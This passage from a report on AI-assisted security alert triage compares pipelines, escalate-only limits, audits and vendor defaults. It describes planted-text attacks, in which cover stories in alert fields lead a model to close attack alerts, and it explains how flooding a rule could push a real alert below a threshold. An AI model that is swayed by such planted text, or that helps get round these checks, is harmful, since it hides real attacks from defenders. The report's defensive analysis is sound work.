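Canale tested the model on 83 attack alerts of types left out of its training. It wrongly closed 36% of them before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. He could not confirm that the reward caused the increase, because a model that always states 0.9 does not reveal its estimate of p. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 moves the break-even point to about 15%, but wrongful closures fell in only one of the two runs with the higher penalty. A second pass through the labelled examples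 worked much better, cutting wrongful closures to 13%.

### Deciding first which alerts the model may touch

Canale's complete pipeline relies less on what the model says about itself. Fixed code sorts the alerts before the model sees any of them:

1. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to an analyst.
2. The code combines all other signals about a person, device or service, or about others linked to it, into a risk score, and raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7.
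3. An alert with a score of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst, and the software does not call the model.
4. The model judges the remaining alerts, and the software closes one only if the model calls it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

If the signals have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the risk is roughly

1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) …

Two signals of weight 0.6 give a risk of 0.84, which is low enough for the model to decide how to handle the alert. A third such signal raises the risk to 0.94, and the model is no longer allowed to decide.

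Over three simulated two-day periods, this pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of the 127, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts, and the other 25 depended on them. With Gemini 4, all 25 also reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The code applies the escalate-only rule to part of the queue by reserving some alerts for analysts. Those alerts stay open whatever the model answers, so the model cannot make the SOC miss an attack that has at least one of them. An attacker with complete control of the model could have made the SOC miss at most 25 of the 127 attacks, or 20%.

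Weaker models show why that ceiling matters. Canale replaced Gemini with three versions of Qwen3-4B that he had trained. The version trained with a single pass through the labelled examples lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks, the one with reinforcement learning lost 4, and the one with two passes lost none. The other 102 attacks were not at risk with any of the three.

For reserved alerts, the pipeline is stricter than the escalate-only rule because the model never reads them and so cannot add findings. A SOC could instead run the model on those alerts and ignore any "benign" answer. In Canale's tests, skipping those alerts reduced model calls by 19%.

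### Why the pipeline lost so few attacks

Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The pipeline raises alerts on the people, devices and services linked to a suspicious one, so a single attack tends to produce several alerts. This redundancy makes more work for analysts, who still had about 91 files a day to open, though fewer than five of them contained no attack.

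Better detection also explains most of the improvement over the earlier tests. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it reviewed alerts from a simpler detection stage and 67% when it reviewed alerts from the new one, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. When Canale removed the limits on closing but retained the better detection, the model lost only four more attacks over the three periods and left 2.5 fewer false positives a day. The limits may therefore prevent few missed attacks when the model is strong and nobody is attacking it.

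After fixing the design, Canale generated three more periods. The pipeline detected 128 attacks, and this time Gemini 4 lost four of them, including two of types he had not used to tune the rules. False positives fell from 20.0 to 5.8 a day. Over all six periods, the model removed about 118 false positives and lost four attacks. A real company would have far fewer attacks, so the model would lose them much less often while saving the same amount of work.

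Only 8 of the first 25 exposed attacks included text that the adaptive attacker could write. In one of these eight, Gemini 4 closed the only alert on a second run without any planted text. In two of the other seven, a cover story led the model to close the targeted alert, but another alert, which the attacker could not influence, stayed open. At least one alert stayed open in each of the seven, though seven is a small sample.

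An attacker might do better by targeting the sorting instead of the model. The code divides a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires in a day, so ten firings a day halve the score. An attacker who can trigger the same rule elsewhere in the company could push a real alert below 0.9 or prevent it altogether. Canale's simulated attacker only wrote text and did not try this, but another of Canale's experiments shows how strong the effect can be. When the simulated staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, recall over attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%.

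A SOC can avoid that weakness by reserving alerts according to facts that an outsider cannot change, such as which rule fired and on which machine. The garden-tool company could reserve every alert rated high or critical, which would include the one from 02:14. Severity is a rough guide, but it can work reasonably well. Suppose the insurer with 3,000 alerts a day reserves the top 900 and lets its model close the others. The model cannot close the attack alert at position 700, but it still closes the one at position 1,500. About 1,110 alerts stay open, and the analysts can read them all in 93 hours and find five of the six attacks. Under the escalate-only rule, they also found five, but they spent 100 hours and left about 1,800 alerts unread.

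### Asking for more evidence before a dismissal

AIDA, which Tsegai and colleagues built after studying failed investigations, makes dismissing an alert harder than escalating it. It divides the work among three model roles and an ordinary program. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. The program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence without the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or orders another round of searches.

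The Judge may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss an alert, it needs either positive evidence of an innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence unless it supports an innocent explanation.

On the ALERT-BENCH alerts, AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), whereas the best of the earlier methods dismissed 91. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for those methods. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the total, and by Tsegai and colleagues' figures, only about 12 of the 230 alerts that AIDA sent to analysts were harmless.

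The drop in missed attacks seems to come from better searching, and probably not from the debate between the roles. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it never decided on an attack alert without finding at least one record. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always to dismiss a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

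The 3.1% also depends heavily on two common kinds of web scanning. AIDA dismissed four of the five attack alerts of other kinds, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate.

In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other one because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge relied on the same evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

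Results varied widely by model. On the smaller set, Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% of the attack alerts, the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 61%, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%. An investigation with GPT-4.1 took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, so the insurer would pay about $330 a day.

Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA against planted text, and they recommend using it to support analysts rather than replace them. The Judge's requirement for evidence could even help an attacker unless that evidence has to come from a record that outsiders cannot write. Otherwise, the testing firm and job number in the 02:14 user agent would seem to meet the requirement.

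### Closing known-harmless patterns with fixed rules

A SOC can also let ordinary code close the alerts its team already understands and leave the model to judge the rest. Wazuh's *Known behavior rules* describes two kinds of rule in Mobius, the company's AI triage product. A "hard" rule closes a matching alert before the model runs. A "soft" rule adds the team's explanation to the model's prompt and lets the model decide.

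The garden-tool company could write a hard rule for its hired testers that requires a match on the detection rule, the testers' registered address and the agreed hours. The attacker behind the 02:14 request could not satisfy this rule by naming the testing firm, and could not easily forge the address. A soft rule would be riskier here because it would give the model evidence that the firm does test the server, which makes the cover story more believable.

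Mobius fills in a new rule's conditions from the alert the analyst is looking at. Any member of the team can create a rule, and someone in a hurry could accept a condition based on a field the sender wrote. Wazuh warns against relying on a known user alone and suggests adding a source and a time window. In Mobius, the team can set an expiry date for a rule or revoke it at once, and can see how many alerts each rule has handled.

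Some products' exceptions never expire. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* says that an exception permanently suppresses alerts with the chosen field values. Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a detection rule that fires when somebody creates a suppression rule in Microsoft's cloud, because an attacker could use one to hide. The detection rule's severity is low, so analysts in a busy SOC may not read its alerts.

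Closing alerts with hard rules reduces the noise but does not improve the model's judgment of the rest. It may, however, make it unnecessary to let the model close alerts. If hard rules closed 60% of the insurer's 3,000 alerts, its analysts could read the other 1,200 in their 100 hours. Given the range of 30% to 95% for low-severity alerts at Databricks, 60% may be realistic in some SOCs but not in others.

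### Checking a sample of the closed alerts

Whatever a SOC lets a model close, it can have analysts check some of the closed alerts at random. Suppose that a share q of them came from attacks and that the analysts check n. The chance that they find no attack is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fraction q of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if n checks find no attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/n of the closed alerts. With 300 such checks, the limit is about 1%.

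That sounds reassuring, but 1% of the closed alerts can be more than all the attack alerts there are. The SOC really wants to know what share of attack alerts the model closes. Let c be the share of all alerts that the model closes and b the share that come from attacks. After n clean checks, the share of attack alerts closed is below about

(3 / n) × (c / b).

The insurer's model closes 90% of alerts, and 0.2% of alerts come from attacks. With 300 clean checks, the formula gives an upper limit of 450%, so the model could still be closing every attack alert. To show that it closes fewer than 10% of them, the analysts would need about 13,500 clean checks, which would take 1,125 hours at five minutes each.

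Audits can still expose a bad model, but slowly. The insurer's model closes 2,697 alerts a day, two of which come from attacks. Checking 300 of the closed alerts takes analysts 25 hours, and on about 79% of days they find neither attack alert. In a month of daily checks they would probably find six or seven attack alerts, by which time the model would have closed about 60.

Auditors can miss attacks too. If they recognise only four in five of the attacks they check, as hurried analysts did in two earlier tests, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3/(0.8n). They should also judge each alert before seeing the model's verdict.

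A SOC can learn much more per check by inserting simulated attacks. If the model leaves all 30 inserted attack alerts open, the SOC can be 95% confident that the model closes fewer than about 10% of similar alerts. This result applies only to attacks like the inserted ones, and the team can insert only attacks that it has thought of.

By the same arithmetic, Canale's first result of no losses among 25 exposed attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 12%, so the four losses on fresh data are not surprising.

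### What commercial products allow

Four companies' own documentation shows how differently products handle closing.

Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow* describes a feature in which a model labels each alert a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. The feature runs automatically only on alerts from detection rules the customer has attached it to. By default, it closes false positives automatically when the model's confidence is between 0.85 and 1. However, Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, a company blog post about the same feature, says that automatic closing is off until the customer turns it on, so a customer should check the setting before attaching the feature to any rules.

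The blog post sensibly suggests that customers first compare the model's labels with their analysts' decisions, then let it close alerts for one rule at a time, and monitor missed attacks more closely than queue length. A customer could also approximate Canale's policy by attaching the feature only to noisy, less serious rules. But the closing setting applies to a whole workspace, so alerts from the severe rules in that workspace would not get the model's notes either.

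Elastic's author page *Maggie Musquez* lists a post on how the company's own SOC team decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, with a breakdown of accuracy at each level of confidence. Musquez (2026), in *Articles by Maggie Musquez*, reports that the AI's verdicts matched the analysts' closure reasons 92% of the time, up from 60%, after the team gave its agents more context, including how analysts had closed the past month's cases from the same rule.

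That 92% measures how often analysts agree with the AI, and they see its verdict before they choose a reason. The team also added a button that closes a case and fills in the notes if the analyst accepts the AI's answer. Both could raise agreement without making the AI more accurate. The case history may also mislead the AI. If a rule has produced 48 false positives in 50 alerts, as in Musquez's example, that history is useful context for the 48 but may make the AI more likely to dismiss the other two.

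Wazuh explains that its Mobius software groups each alert the model escalates with related ones, then has a model examine them again before a person sees them. An attack therefore reaches an analyst only if it is escalated at both automated stages.

Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a product that by default analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, up to 560 a day. Canale's policy does the reverse, keeping the riskiest alerts away from the model. The difference matters less here because the documentation describes verdicts and filtering but no automatic closing. It says the filtering removes routine or low-value alerts from review, and this could still hide an attack. The company advises customers to begin with a few serious alerts and regularly review those the product labels false positives or inconclusive.

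CrowdStrike lets customers choose whether to escalate, close or route a detection after its Charlotte AI has judged it. CrowdStrike says the product takes no automated response actions by default.

| Product | What the AI may do to an alert | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Label it, and close false positives above a confidence threshold | Closing on from 0.85, according to the documentation, or off, according to the blog |
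| Wazuh Mobius | Escalate or suppress it | On for every alert that no hard rule has closed and no noise filter has removed |
| Stellar Cyber | Give a verdict and filter what analysts review | On for cases scoring 75 or more |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Give a verdict that the customer's own workflow can use to close it | No automated response actions |

None of these defaults reserves the most serious alerts for people the way Canale's policy does. Customers who want that protection have to set it up themselves.

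### The arrangements compared

The figures below come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The first four rows all use Canale's simulator, but the fourth also has a better detection stage. Its false positives without the model were 17.8 a day in the first three periods and 20.0 a day in the fresh periods.

| Arrangement | Attacks lost | Alerts left for analysts | Resistance to planted text |
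|---|---|---|---|
| Model closes nothing | 0 of 39 | 32.7 false positives a day | Complete: no text can close an alert through the model |
| Flash-lite closes at confidence 0.7 | 17 of 39 | 2.7 false positives a day | Weak: attacker closed 56% of targeted cases within eight tries |
| Flash-lite closes at confidence 0.9 and risk below 0.9 | 11 of 39 | 7.3 false positives a day | Limited: 30% within eight tries |
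| Fixed policy first, then Gemini 4 | 0 of 127, then 4 of 128 on fresh data | 5.8 false positives a day | Strong: none of 7 targeted attacks lost, and at most 25 of the first 127 exposed |
| AIDA | Not counted; dismissed 7 of 225 attack alerts | 230 of 1,247 alerts, about 12 of them harmless | Unknown |
| Fixed rules close known patterns | Depends on how narrow the rules are | 5% to 70% of low-severity alerts at Databricks | Nobody can persuade a fixed rule, but an attacker may be able to match it |
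| Random audit of closed alerts | Prevents none directly, and reveals frequent losses in time | Adds the audited alerts to the day's work | Catches a deceived model only when the sample includes its mistakes |
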